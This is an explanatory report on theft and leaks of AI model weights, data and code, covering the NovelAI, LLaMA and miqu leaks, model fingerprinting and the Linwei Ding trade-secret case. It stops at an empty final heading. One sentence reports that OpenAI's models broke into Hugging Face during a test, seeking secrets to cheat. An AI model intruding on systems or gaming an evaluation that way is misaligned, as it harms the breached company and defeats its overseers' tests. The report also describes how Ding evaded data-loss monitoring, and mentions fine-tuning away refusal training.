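# Theft of AI model weights and training data: the known cases and why so few are disclosed

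## What can be stolen from an AI developer

Stealing AI models or training data means copying, without permission, the most valuable files an AI developer holds. A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and its training data is the text, images and other material it learned from. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their best models over the internet but keep the files secret. Someone who obtained a copy of a model could run it without paying, alter it, and use it in ways the developer forbids. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists those who might want a copy, from amateur hackers to nation-states.

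### How training produces the weights

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network, a program that passes data through many layers of simple calculating units. Units in one layer connect to units in the next, and each connection has a number that sets how much one unit's result counts in the next unit's sum. These numbers are the *model weights*. Engineers also call them parameters, a term that includes a few other learned numbers. A trained model consists of its weights and the program that runs them.

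Training sets the weights. The developer first gathers *training data*: text, code and often images, plus, for the later stages, human ratings of answers and exercises with solutions that a computer can check. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network starts with arbitrary weights and guesses each next token. After each batch of guesses, an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the errors. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. In post-training, the developer adjusts the same weights again by rewarding answers that people prefer or that turn out to be correct.

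The cost of developing a model is hard to pin down. The American research organisation RAND, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) gives a far lower figure for DeepSeek V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, of $5.576 million for 2.788 million chip-hours at two dollars each. But *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that this figure covers only the final run and excludes earlier research and experiments. It cites analysts who estimate DeepSeek's spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A thief who copies the finished weights avoids the cost of both the experiments and the final run.

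A copy of the weights works because they do not change after training. To answer a question, the program reads the weights and carries out a long series of multiplications and additions, a process called inference. The same weights in the same program produce the same model on any suitable machine. According to RAND, someone with stolen weights needs only two other things: computing power for inference, whose cost RAND put in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the architecture, which is the plan of layers and connections that the weights fit into. A thief might be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights.

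Someone with a copy of a model can also train it further. Developers routinely update a model without repeating pre-training by fine-tuning it, which means training it on a comparatively small set of new examples. A thief could use the same method to adapt the model to a new task, or to undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

No one needs to steal the weights of an *open-weight model*, because its developer has published them for anyone to download, as DeepSeek does and as Meta did with its Llama models. The developer of a *closed model* lets others use it but keeps the weights secret. Most *frontier models*, those at or near the highest capability available at the time, are closed. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, so part of what a thief gains is a head start.

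### Weights, data, code and insights

Besides weights and training data, a developer holds source code and what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call *algorithmic insights*, the methods and design knowledge that make a model better. A thief can do very different things with each of the four.

Anyone who steals a frontier model's weights can immediately run the model, adapt it and profit from it without doing their own research. But a thief who cannot train models will need to steal again to get the next generation.

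Training data, by contrast, yields a model only after someone trains on it, which takes chips, code and skill. Much of it is also not secret, since developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, as RAND notes. But an outsider could not simply re-collect the material that the developer commissioned or processed, namely human ratings, exercises, and filtered and deduplicated text. A thief can also exploit any personal or confidential records in the data without a model. The relative value of weights and data is less settled.

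Source code includes the programs that prepare data, spread a training run over thousands of chips and run the finished model. The code for running a model is of little use without the weights. Someone who steals only the training code still needs data and chips, which he may not be able to afford. A developer can release one kind of code without the other, as Meta did when it released Llama's weights with the code for running the models but not the code for training them.

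Insights overlap with code, but they can also exist in other forms. The same training recipe may exist as a program, as an internal document and in the memory of the people who wrote it, and a thief can go after any of these. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a few lines of code, a glimpse of a screen or a brief conversation can be enough to pass on some insights. RAND made a similar point about model architecture, which an engineer can memorize.

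These insights can nevertheless be very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model by rewarding answers that people prefer. A rival that obtained this method before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model it trained afterwards. They therefore argue that certain insights are in some respects more valuable than any single model, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use them, or a buyer who does. Someone who steals weights can also recover some of the methods behind them by studying them.

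All four assets can be *trade secrets*, which are information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A web page that anyone can read is not a trade secret, no matter what a developer later does with it.

### The hardware a thief would need

Large models need powerful computers to run. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and a download of about 1.56 terabytes, too much for most people's laptops, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here*. In a test of its own product, the chip maker AMD ran the model on eight of its data-centre processors. This suggests that one well-equipped server is enough to run such a model, whereas training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips or more.

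Even that requirement is loosening. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) describes how to run a model of about 750 billion parameters on a laptop with 24 gigabytes of memory, although the stored files take up 337.6 gibibytes, about fourteen times as much. A design called mixture of experts helps by dividing most of the weights into blocks, called experts, and using only a few of them for each token. Kimi K3, for example, uses 16 out of 896. The other blocks can stay on the disk until they are needed. Fetching them takes time, so a laptop may be enough for one patient user but far too slow for a service with thousands of customers. The lower requirement matters more to a small criminal group than to a state that wanted a frontier model, which would presumably have the servers.

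### Theft, leak, exposure, unauthorised access and distillation

News reports and research papers use "model theft" for several different acts. This section illustrates the differences with an invented company, Larkfield, which has a closed model.

*Theft* is copying by someone who had no right to the material or who exceeded the access they were given. For example, a Larkfield engineer who is allowed to open the weights for his work commits theft if he copies them to a private drive in the week before he joins a competitor.

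A *leak* is the publication of restricted material without the owner's permission, whoever took it. If Larkfield lends the weights to a university for safety tests and a student there posts them on a file-sharing site, that is a leak. An event can be both a theft and a leak, as it would have been if the engineer had posted his copy. A leak is very hard to undo because a hosting site can delete the files, but nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

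*Exposure* means that an error made material accessible to outsiders, whether or not anyone is known to have copied it. For example, a Larkfield administrator sets a storage folder to "public" by mistake, and for three weeks anyone with the address can download the company's training data.

*Unauthorised access* is the use of a model or system without permission. For example, a stranger might buy a customer's stolen password and run up a month of charges on Larkfield's model, while the weights stay on the company's servers.

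*Distillation* means training one model on the answers of another. A competitor sends Larkfield's model two million questions through ordinary paid accounts and trains its own model on the replies. The resulting model behaves somewhat like Larkfield's but has different weights. The technique is standard. DeepSeek trained several specialist models for its V4 series and then combined their skills in a single model by distillation (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Disputes arise when the answers come from someone else's model and its owner objects.

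Published definitions of model theft do not follow these distinctions. *Security Analysis of ChatGPT* (2025) uses the heading "Model Theft" for a case of distillation, in which an attacker collects a model's answers to a large set of public images and trains a substitute on them. *FALC* (2026), a proposal for the forensic investigation of AI systems, defines model theft by its intended result, "a functionally identical copy" of a proprietary model. Under that definition, the engineer's copy counts, a very good distillation might count, and stolen training data does not. Totals based on such different definitions cannot be meaningfully combined.

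Reports on whether model weights have been stolen can seem to contradict each other unless leaks are distinguished from thefts. RAND wrote in 2024 of at least one known case in which one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked, while Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025.

### Sizes and copying times

The time needed to copy these files over a network depends on their size and the speed of the line. The size of a weight file is the number of parameters times the space each one takes, commonly two bytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes (GB). At eight bits to a byte, that is 1,120 billion bits, which a line carrying one gigabit (a billion bits) per second can transfer in about 19 minutes. The table applies the same calculation to a larger model and to a set of training text. The figures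 are illustrative, describe no actual theft, and assume that the copier has the whole line and that it runs at full speed throughout.

| Illustration | Space per item | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of 70 billion parameters | 2 bytes | 140 GB | about 19 minutes |
| Model of 1 trillion parameters | 2 bytes | 2 terabytes (TB) | about 4.4 hours |
| Text set of 15 trillion tokens | roughly 4 bytes | 60 TB | about 5.6 days |

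Real models fall in the same range. Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) also gives 140 GB for Meta's model of that size, and 35 GB if each parameter takes half a byte. At 35 GB, copying the model would take less than five minutes instead of 19. Storing the numbers less precisely in this way is called quantization. The page for *Llama 3.1 70B Instruct FP8*, a version of a later Llama model that uses one byte for most parameters, gives a saving of about half. Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as the trillion-parameter model in the table but takes up less space, because its files average only about four and a half bits per parameter. Copying it would take about three and a half hours.

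The text dataset in the table is small by current standards. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 14.8 trillion training tokens for DeepSeek V3 and 36 trillion for Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. DeepSeek trained the larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens. At four bytes each, those would take up 132 TB and need about twelve days to transfer over the same line. Ordinary compression makes text much smaller, so a thief who compressed the data first would need less time. Images and video would add to the transfer time.

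RAND considers the large size of frontier weights helpful to the defender, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice or block than a short document. That is true if the thief is in a hurry, but spreading the transfer of the trillion-parameter model's two terabytes over thirty days would take only about six megabits per second, roughly the traffic of one high-definition film stream. A thief who can get a portable drive to the right machine could also carry the two terabytes out in a coat pocket.

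However thieves take the files, they take a copy, so the original stays on the developer's server and the model keeps serving customers. The developer learns of the theft only if someone notices an odd entry in an access log or an unusual volume of traffic, or if the copy surfaces elsewhere. When an employee shares an insight in conversation, there is no log entry to find.

The public therefore learns of a theft after two delays. The *detection lag* runs from the theft to its discovery by the victim, and the *disclosure lag* runs from that discovery to the day the incident becomes public. If the Larkfield engineer copies the weights in March, the company notices in September, and a court filing reveals the theft the following May, the detection lag is six months and the disclosure lag is eight.

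## Model weights that appeared online

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that there were "no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft" as of December 2025. The statement appears in a box about closed models, which also warns that closed weights can get out "through theft or leakage", so a leak alone would not contradict it. The infiltration of Microsoft's email systems would not contradict it either, because the box lists that as a different kind of breach.

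Restricted weights have nevertheless appeared on the open internet at least three times. The files came from the image service NovelAI (October 2022), Meta (March 2023) and the French company Mistral (January 2024), and each company acknowledged in some way that they were its own. Whether these cases count against the statement depends on who copied the files, what access that person had and how capable the model was.

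### NovelAI's anime model

Anlatan, an American company founded in June 2021, runs the website NovelAI. One of its models drew pictures in the style of Japanese animation. Anlatan had made it by further training Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone could download, on its own collection of images. Customers could use the new model through the website, but Anlatan kept its weights private.

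In October 2022 these weights began to circulate as checkpoints, which are files that store a model's weights at some point in training. The best evidence that the files were genuine comes from Anlatan's own complaints under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the American law that lets copyright owners demand that websites remove copies of their work. On 12 November Anlatan sent Google two complaints about notebooks on Colab, Google's service for running programs in a browser. Anlatan wrote that people were using the notebooks to distribute leaked NovelAI checkpoints without authorisation.

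An anonymous user later copied both complaints into a post on Hugging Face, the leading site for sharing models, under the title *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* ("suspected copyright infringement"). Other users called the post spam and denied that its writer was connected with Anlatan. But GitHub, where programmers store and share code, publicly archives the complaints it receives. The archive includes a longer complaint from Anlatan (2022), dated 30 November, so the case does not depend on the Hugging Face post.

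In that notice, Anlatan accused a GitHub user of posting links to its leaked software, along with a copy of part of the system that ran its service. The original was in a private location that the user had no permission to access. Anlatan wrote that this was the second time it had caught the user distributing "our model and development code". The company listed 23 more copies of the repository (the project's folder on GitHub) made by other users, and swore under penalty of perjury that its information was accurate.

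Anlatan did not say in these notices how the files had left the company or who took them. As far as the notices show, it had never given the weights to outsiders, so whoever first copied them almost certainly had no right to do so, which makes the case a theft as well as a leak. The model was a specialised version of a free image generator, not a frontier model, and a competitor could have made something similar by fine-tuning the same base.

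What became of the copies remained unclear after the takedowns. The anonymous poster on Hugging Face also claimed that the publisher of another image model, Anything v3, had confessed to infringing Anlatan's copyright, but other users dismissed the proof as useless. In August 2024 NovelAI itself uploaded the weights of its first full anime model to Hugging Face, describing it on the page as its oldest anime model and allowing research and personal use. According to NovelAI's *Image Generation Models*, the company also released the weights of a sister model, trained on fewer and cleaner images, after removing that model from its website's menu.

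### Meta's LLaMA

Meta, by contrast, shared its weights deliberately. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Researchers at universities, public bodies, civil-society groups and industry labs could apply for the weights, which Google and OpenAI did not allow for their best models. Meta decided each application case by case and allowed only noncommercial research.

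The arrangement lasted about a week. On 3 March someone posted a torrent of the models on the anonymous forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. The newsletter article *Runaway LLaMA* notes that the torrent offered the entire package. People who download a torrent pass pieces of the files on to each other, so the owner has no central server to shut down.

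The torrent also contained the personal download link that Meta had sent to the leaker. A developer who goes by the name shawwn (2023) told the news site The Verge how he found it and published the transcript. He began downloading the torrent, saw that it would take more than sixteen hours, and looked through the pieces that had already arrived. The link was in one of them. It still worked and delivered the models from Meta's own servers at 220 megabytes per second. At two bytes per parameter, the four models total about 236 gigabytes, which would take roughly 18 minutes to download at that speed.

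Shawwn announced the link online, and Meta disabled it within two hours. He then spent ninety minutes uploading a complete copy to a Cloudflare storage service that does not charge by the amount downloaded. He changed his download program to fetch the files from there, and he assumes thousands of people used it.

The link in the torrent made it almost certain that the files were authentic. Shawwn thought that the leaker was an approved outsider rather than a Meta employee, and that Meta could identify the person by checking the link against its list of issued links.

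Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and that the company stood by its way of releasing the model (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). On 20 March, an agent for Meta sent GitHub a takedown notice for shawwn's download program and claimed that most of the copies other users had made also infringed Meta's rights (Meta, 2023). GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. This removed a convenient way to get the weights, but the files were on Cloudflare and on the computers of everyone who had finished downloading the torrent.

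US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley doubted that "leak" was the right word, and put it in quotation marks when they wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June 2023. They argued that Meta should have known the model would spread because its protections were so weak. They asked how many researchers had received the weights, how Meta had chosen them, what takedown notices it had sent, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on its own servers. They also noted that people were already using LLaMA to write profiles and conversations on the dating app Tinder.

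This was a leak by the definitions used here, because the person who posted the torrent had received the files legitimately but had no right to publish them. LLaMA was briefly near the frontier. Based on Meta's published test results, shawwn considered it about as good as OpenAI's GPT-3 and much better than earlier models that anyone could download. OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 later the same month. RAND's remark that one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked fits LLaMA better than the other two.

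Many of the people who downloaded LLaMA complained on Twitter for several days that it produced bad text and repeated itself endlessly. Shawwn blamed the settings in Meta's sample code, which did nothing to discourage repetition and made the choice of words too random. After changing them, he found the model impressive. The downloaded weights were complete, but people had to know how to run them to get good results.

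### Mistral's miqu

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a 70-billion-parameter language model to Hugging Face under the name miqu-1-70b. The same day an anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link on 4chan. VentureBeat reported the speculation that followed. The model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and some readers thought the name stood for "Mistral quantized", meaning that its weights were stored at lower precision. Others suspected a publicity stunt, because Mistral had released an earlier model by torrent with little announcement.

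Interest grew because the model performed well. In most of the users' early tests, it matched or beat Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had published, and on one test it came second only to GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. These were quick trials by enthusiasts, so they give only a rough idea of the model's ability.

A few days after the upload, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that the model was his company's and wrote that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. He said the leaked version was a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had made by retraining Meta's Llama 2 as soon as it had access to all its chips. He added that Mistral had made good progress since.

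Mensch left a joking comment under the upload, suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", and did not ask Hugging Face to remove the files. Another user, in a discussion headed *Ethical issue(s)*, asked for them to be removed out of respect for Mistral and got mostly mocking replies. One user promised to upload the model again if it disappeared, and another promised to share it by torrent. Someone else had already produced an unquantised version, and by then a takedown would have accomplished little.

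This was also a leak, and its chain of custody is unusually clear because Mistral supplied the model to a customer, and the customer's employee published it. Miqu was close to the frontier but still behind GPT-4, which was ten months old, and Mensch described Miqu as a model his company had moved past. Miqu was also partly open-weight from the start, because it was built on Llama 2, which was free to download.

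### How people establish whose model it is

The name on a leaked file is not reliable evidence of its origin, because anyone can upload weights under an invented name and the owner may be the only party with the original to compare them with. Outsiders had good clues about where miqu came from, but the question was settled only when Mensch commented on it.

Mensch did not explain how the watermark worked. Developers usually watermark a model by building a deliberate pattern into its weights or its answers, which they can then look for in a suspicious copy. If each customer's copy has a different pattern, the developer can also tell whose copy leaked. Mensch knew that the leak came from a customer's employee, which is consistent with individual marks, but he may have learned it another way. Meta's personal download links served a similar purpose, but only because the leaker forgot to remove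 his, and a watermark inside the weights is harder to remove.

A published takedown notice lets outsiders cite the owner's claim instead of relying on forum rumours. Anlatan told GitHub under penalty of perjury that the files were its own, and GitHub published the statement. A notice is still one party's account, and neither GitHub nor Google examined the weights to check it. Copyright also may not cover weights at all, since an algorithm computes them, largely from other people's text.

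Notices are much less effective at getting the material back. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* reports that Anthropic had GitHub remove more than 8,000 copies and adaptations after it accidentally leaked the source code of its programming tool Claude Code in 2026. One programmer used AI tools to rewrite the code in other programming languages, and his version stayed available. The leak included no weights, but someone could also disguise weights, for example by fine-tuning the model or merging it with another.

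Researchers have developed ways to recognise a model after such changes. Models trained separately start from different random numbers and end up with very different weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model stays measurably close to the original. *modelDNA* (2026) uses a sample of a model's weights as a fingerprint to compare with another model's. Its literature review counts at least ten papers from 2024 to 2026 on signs of ancestry that survive fine-tuning, merging, quantization and, in some cases, deliberate rewriting of the weights in a different form.

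The fingerprints can even reveal the recipe of a merged model. Merging usually means averaging the weights of two or more models, with a larger share for one than for another. Suppose that at one position model A has the weight 0.20, model B has 0.60 and the suspicious model has 0.44. A mixture of 40% A and 60% B gives exactly 0.44. One position proves little, because many unrelated models could have the same weight there by chance. *modelDNA* therefore uses least squares to calculate the shares that best fit a whole sample of positions. It checked the results against merged models whose makers had published the recipe.

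A test like this might settle the old dispute about whether Anything v3 descends from the NovelAI leak. NovelAI has published its weights, so anyone can compare them with those of a suspected descendant. When a model's weights are still secret, only its owner has the fingerprint needed for the comparison.

An investigator can also make a wrong accusation, which *modelDNA* considers worse than missing a match. Many models legally share an open ancestor. Miqu would have shown a relationship to Llama 2 that had nothing to do with the leak, and two companies that both fine-tuned Llama 2 would have similar models even if neither had copied the other. To show that a model descends from a stolen one, an investigator has to find a similarity that a common ancestor does not explain.

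### Whether the statement holds

The three cases differ on the points that decide whether they contradict the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

| Model | Access of the person who let it out | Owner's acknowledgement | Position relative to the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Apparently none | Copyright complaints, one of them sworn | Well behind; a specialised image model |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Approved for research | Takedown notice; Meta did not deny the leak | Near it for a short time |
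| miqu, 2024 | Employee of an early customer | Public statement by the chief executive | Close behind; already an old model |

Narrowly defined, theft means that someone copied the weights of a closed frontier model without permission to hold them, and that the owner or another strong source confirmed it. None of the three cases meets this definition, because NovelAI's model was not a frontier model, and the people who leaked LLaMA and miqu had received the files through channels the owners had set up.

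If the theft of any closed model counts, NovelAI's case is enough to disprove the statement. Anlatan is an interested party, and no court or independent investigator has confirmed its complaints. But the company knew its own files and had no obvious reason to invent the leak of a model whose value depended on secrecy.

The definition of theft used here also includes copying beyond the access given, which puts the other two cases in doubt as well. The customer's employee may have been allowed to open Mistral's model at work, but surely not to upload a copy to Hugging Face. In the LLaMA case, Shawwn is an even plainer example than the leaker. He downloaded the models from Meta's own servers with a link Meta had issued to somebody else, then publicly described how he had done it. This fits the definition because he had no permission to take the weights, though few people would call it a heist.

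The narrow reading is probably the intended one. The box is about closed models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and that nation-states might want, and neither an anime generator nor an old model based on Llama 2 fits that description. But the sentence doesn't state those limits, so someone who sees it quoted alone could easily conclude, wrongly, that nobody has ever stolen a model's weights.

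Lesser-known or later incidents do not change this result. Stable Diffusion leaked on 4chan in August 2022, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, but the entry cites only one report, and the developer was about to release the model for free anyway.

The most serious candidate from 2026 is the July break-in at Hugging Face, because companies keep models there. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company had found no sign of tampering with public models. It did not report any stolen weights, though the company was still checking whether the intruder had reached partner or customer data. OpenAI later said that its own models had carried out the attack during a test, looking for secret information that would help them cheat. That counts as unauthorised access,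 and perhaps as theft of data. The thieves who struck Mistral in 2026 took source code. Prosecutors have also accused insiders of theft, but those cases are documented in court records rather than by files that surfaced online.

### What a published copy can reveal

All three leaks became known because the leakers wanted other people to have the models. They posted the weights on 4chan and Hugging Face, where thousands of enthusiasts were eager to try new models and talk about them. An intelligence service or a competitor would keep stolen weights secret, because publishing them would give everyone else access, alert the victim and start a search for the culprit.

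The record of known leaks can therefore be badly misleading about who steals models. If twenty thieves obtained weights over several years, and two were hobbyists who posted the files while eighteen worked for states or rival companies and kept quiet, the public would learn only of the two hobbyists' thefts. It would see the same two cases if the other eighteen thefts had never happened, so the record is not reliable evidence of how often spies succeed.

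Leaked weights have attracted attention quickly. Users spotted miqu on the day it appeared and were comparing it with GPT-4 soon afterwards. LLaMA was on 4chan, GitHub and Cloudflare within days. If someone openly posted the weights of the best closed model of the day, enthusiasts would very likely recognise it within a week, if only by how well it performed. No such leak has surfaced, so it is fairly safe to conclude that nobody has publicly posted such a model, but this doesn't show whether anyone holds a private copy.

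Weaker or disguised models are easier to miss. Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and research cited by *modelDNA* found that more than 60% of the models on the site had no documented parentage. A stolen model of middling quality could go unnoticed among them if it were fine-tuned and renamed. Even a model that attracts attention can be hard to trace. In September 2024, promoters of Reflection-70B presented it as a breakthrough in fine-tuning, and their claims were discredited only when users compared its weights with those of other models. That confusion could have arisen without any theft, and users could make the comparison only because the weights were public.

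A competitor that put stolen weights into a commercial product would keep the files on its own servers and show customers only the model's answers. From those answers alone, an outsider would struggle to tell a stolen copy from a model that the competitor had trained by distillation.

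## Criminal cases and lawsuits

Courts can obtain evidence that a competitor or a former employee would never show an outsider. The FBI can seize laptops with a warrant, judges can order companies to hand over files, and witnesses who lie under oath risk prison. Court records are therefore the most detailed public accounts of stolen AI secrets, but their reliability varies. A complaint or an indictment contains one side's allegations. A guilty plea or a verdict is much stronger evidence, while the dismissal of a lawsuit often leaves unclear what happened.

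The most complete record comes from the trial of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied documents about the company's AI supercomputers. None of the American cases described here led to a finding that anyone had stolen a model's weights. The closest is a Chinese judgment about a comic-book filter in a video app.

### What the owner has to prove

Most of these cases depend on trade-secret law, which protects only owners who took reasonable measures to keep their information secret. Measures can be reasonable even if they failed to stop the thief. But a company that left its files open to everyone could lose even if the defendant clearly took them.

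Prosecutors can bring charges of theft of trade secrets and economic espionage. Theft of trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison per count and requires that the thief meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew that the owner would be harmed. Economic espionage carries up to fifteen years per count and requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body connected with one. A company can also sue for damages by showing that someone improperly acquired, disclosed or used its secret.

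If someone posts a closed model's weights online, the developer can still sue that person under trade-secret law, but it may lose trade-secret protection against everyone else.

### How Linwei Ding copied Google's documents

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software that helps graphics chips run machine-learning programs efficiently. His job gave him access to confidential information about the company's data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded such information to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023, by which time the account held more than 1,000 files.

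Google's software monitored and logged transfers out of its network. Ding got around it by copying the contents of internal documents into Apple Notes on his company laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. Prosecutors said this helped him evade immediate detection, presumably because the PDFs no longer looked like Google's files.

The documents covered the design of Google's Tensor Processing Units (the chips it builds for AI), its machines for graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They contained no model weights or training data. A competitor would have learned from them how to build the kind of machine that trains a model like Google's Gemini, but would still have had to build it and train a model. The prosecution's experts testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design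 process", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, emailed Ding about a job as chief technology officer, paying about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and stock. Ding spent five months in China from October 2022 and met investors for Rongshu. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to sell software for managing AI supercomputers. He sent colleagues there a document claiming experience with Google's ten-thousand-processor platform and adding, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

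### How Google found out

Google first noticed Ding's uploads on 2 December 2023, when he added more files to a second personal account while in China. Six days later he told a company investigator that he only wanted a record of his own work and did not intend to leave. He signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all copies, but did not mention the 1,000 files in the first account.

He then took another copy. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He sent his resignation on 26 December, so the download came after he had signed the statement. He had also booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January.

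On 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing the month before. It cut off his access, searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when he was in China. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

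Google therefore found the files about nineteen months after the first upload and almost eight months after the main series ended. Public disclosure then took little more than two months, until prosecutors announced the first charges in March 2024. The evidence had been in Google's logs the whole time, but no one looked for it until Ding had made a careless second upload and given a public talk, because the interview about the second upload had not led Google to the first.

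### How much he took

Published figures for the amount of material in the ex-Google engineer's case range from 105 documents to an estimated 14,000 pages. The figure is more than 1,000 files with confidential information in the superseding indictment, and more than two thousand pages in the Justice Department's announcement of the verdict. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports the government's total as 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages.

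The figures probably differ mostly because they count different things. Prosecutors asked the jury to treat only 105 of the documents as trade secrets. At about nineteen pages each, those would come to two thousand pages, which is a plausible length. If that is what the two-thousand-page figure counts, the larger numbers would cover everything confidential that Ding copied. Some reports of the trial still use a figure of more than 500 files, which matches the original charges and predates the fuller count.

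### The trial and the question of reasonable measures

On 29 January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of documents. The trial lasted eleven days, and Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that the jury reached its verdict in about three hours.

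Ding's lawyers did not seriously contest that he had copied the files. They argued that the documents were not trade secrets because more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them, some had no confidentiality notice, and patents had already disclosed some of the information. His lawyer Grant Fondo told the jury that nobody at Google seemed to understand the company's labelling system.

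The indictment describes guards, badge readers, two-factor logins, activity logs, confidentiality agreements and training, and states that only employees whose work required it could see the secrets. That is hard to reconcile with the defence's figure of 160,000. The jurors had to mark which documents they considered trade secrets, and they marked some in all seven categories. Prosecutors can therefore win a conviction even when an AI company's internal access is fairly loose, at least if the company can show a good deal of other security.

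Fondo also argued of the documents that Ding "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them". This was a reasonable point about harm but a weak defence, because the law punishes copying intended to benefit someone else even if the plan fails. Prosecutors showed that Ding had uploaded more documents when investors asked for technical details.

### Why the espionage convictions fell

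On 20 August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria let the theft convictions stand but threw out the seven espionage convictions. He threw them out because the thefts that prosecutors had put to the jury ended in April 2023, while the evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from September to December of that year. In November Ding showed colleagues a presentation that cited Chinese government policy on AI, and in December he prepared an application to a state-backed talent programme in Shanghai.

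The prosecutors replied that Ding had planned all along to work with the Chinese state, and that his download in December 2023 was part of the same crime. Chhabria answered that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft. Fondo said the prosecutors could have fixed the problem with a few sentences at trial.

The judge wrote that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). But the judge saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the state or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. After the verdict, an FBI official had called the case the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, which is no longer true unless a higher court restores the verdict.

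The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction for theft (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

### The sentence and the sanctions

On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* gives the fine as $25,000, but Miller (2026), in a report for the legal news service MLex, gives it as $2,500.

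The sentence was short given the ten-year maximum on each of seven counts, but it exceeded the normal range. The defence argued that this range was zero to six months because Google had suffered no actual loss, and asked for three months of home confinement. It said that Zhisuan was defunct, that Ding cared for his eight-year-old son, and that he would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company. Judge Chhabria called the theft "systematic" and "brazen" and rejected a sentence without prison.

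The argument about loss could matter in a future case about weights. Google still had its documents, and nobody showed that a competitor had built anything with them. A court would have the same difficulty measuring the loss if someone copied a frontier model and was caught before running it, since the developer would still have the model and all its customers. The court could value the copy at the cost of training, but a defence lawyer would surely object that the developer hadn't lost that money.

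In October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the start-up programme MiraclePlus and on three companies linked to it. It said that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed capital in exchange for a share of the company. This matches the indictment, according to which Ding signed over seven percent to a MiraclePlus affiliate. MiraclePlus denied investing at all, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious". No court has ruled on the dispute, because the State Department can impose such sanctions without a trial.

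### xAI's suits against an engineer and OpenAI

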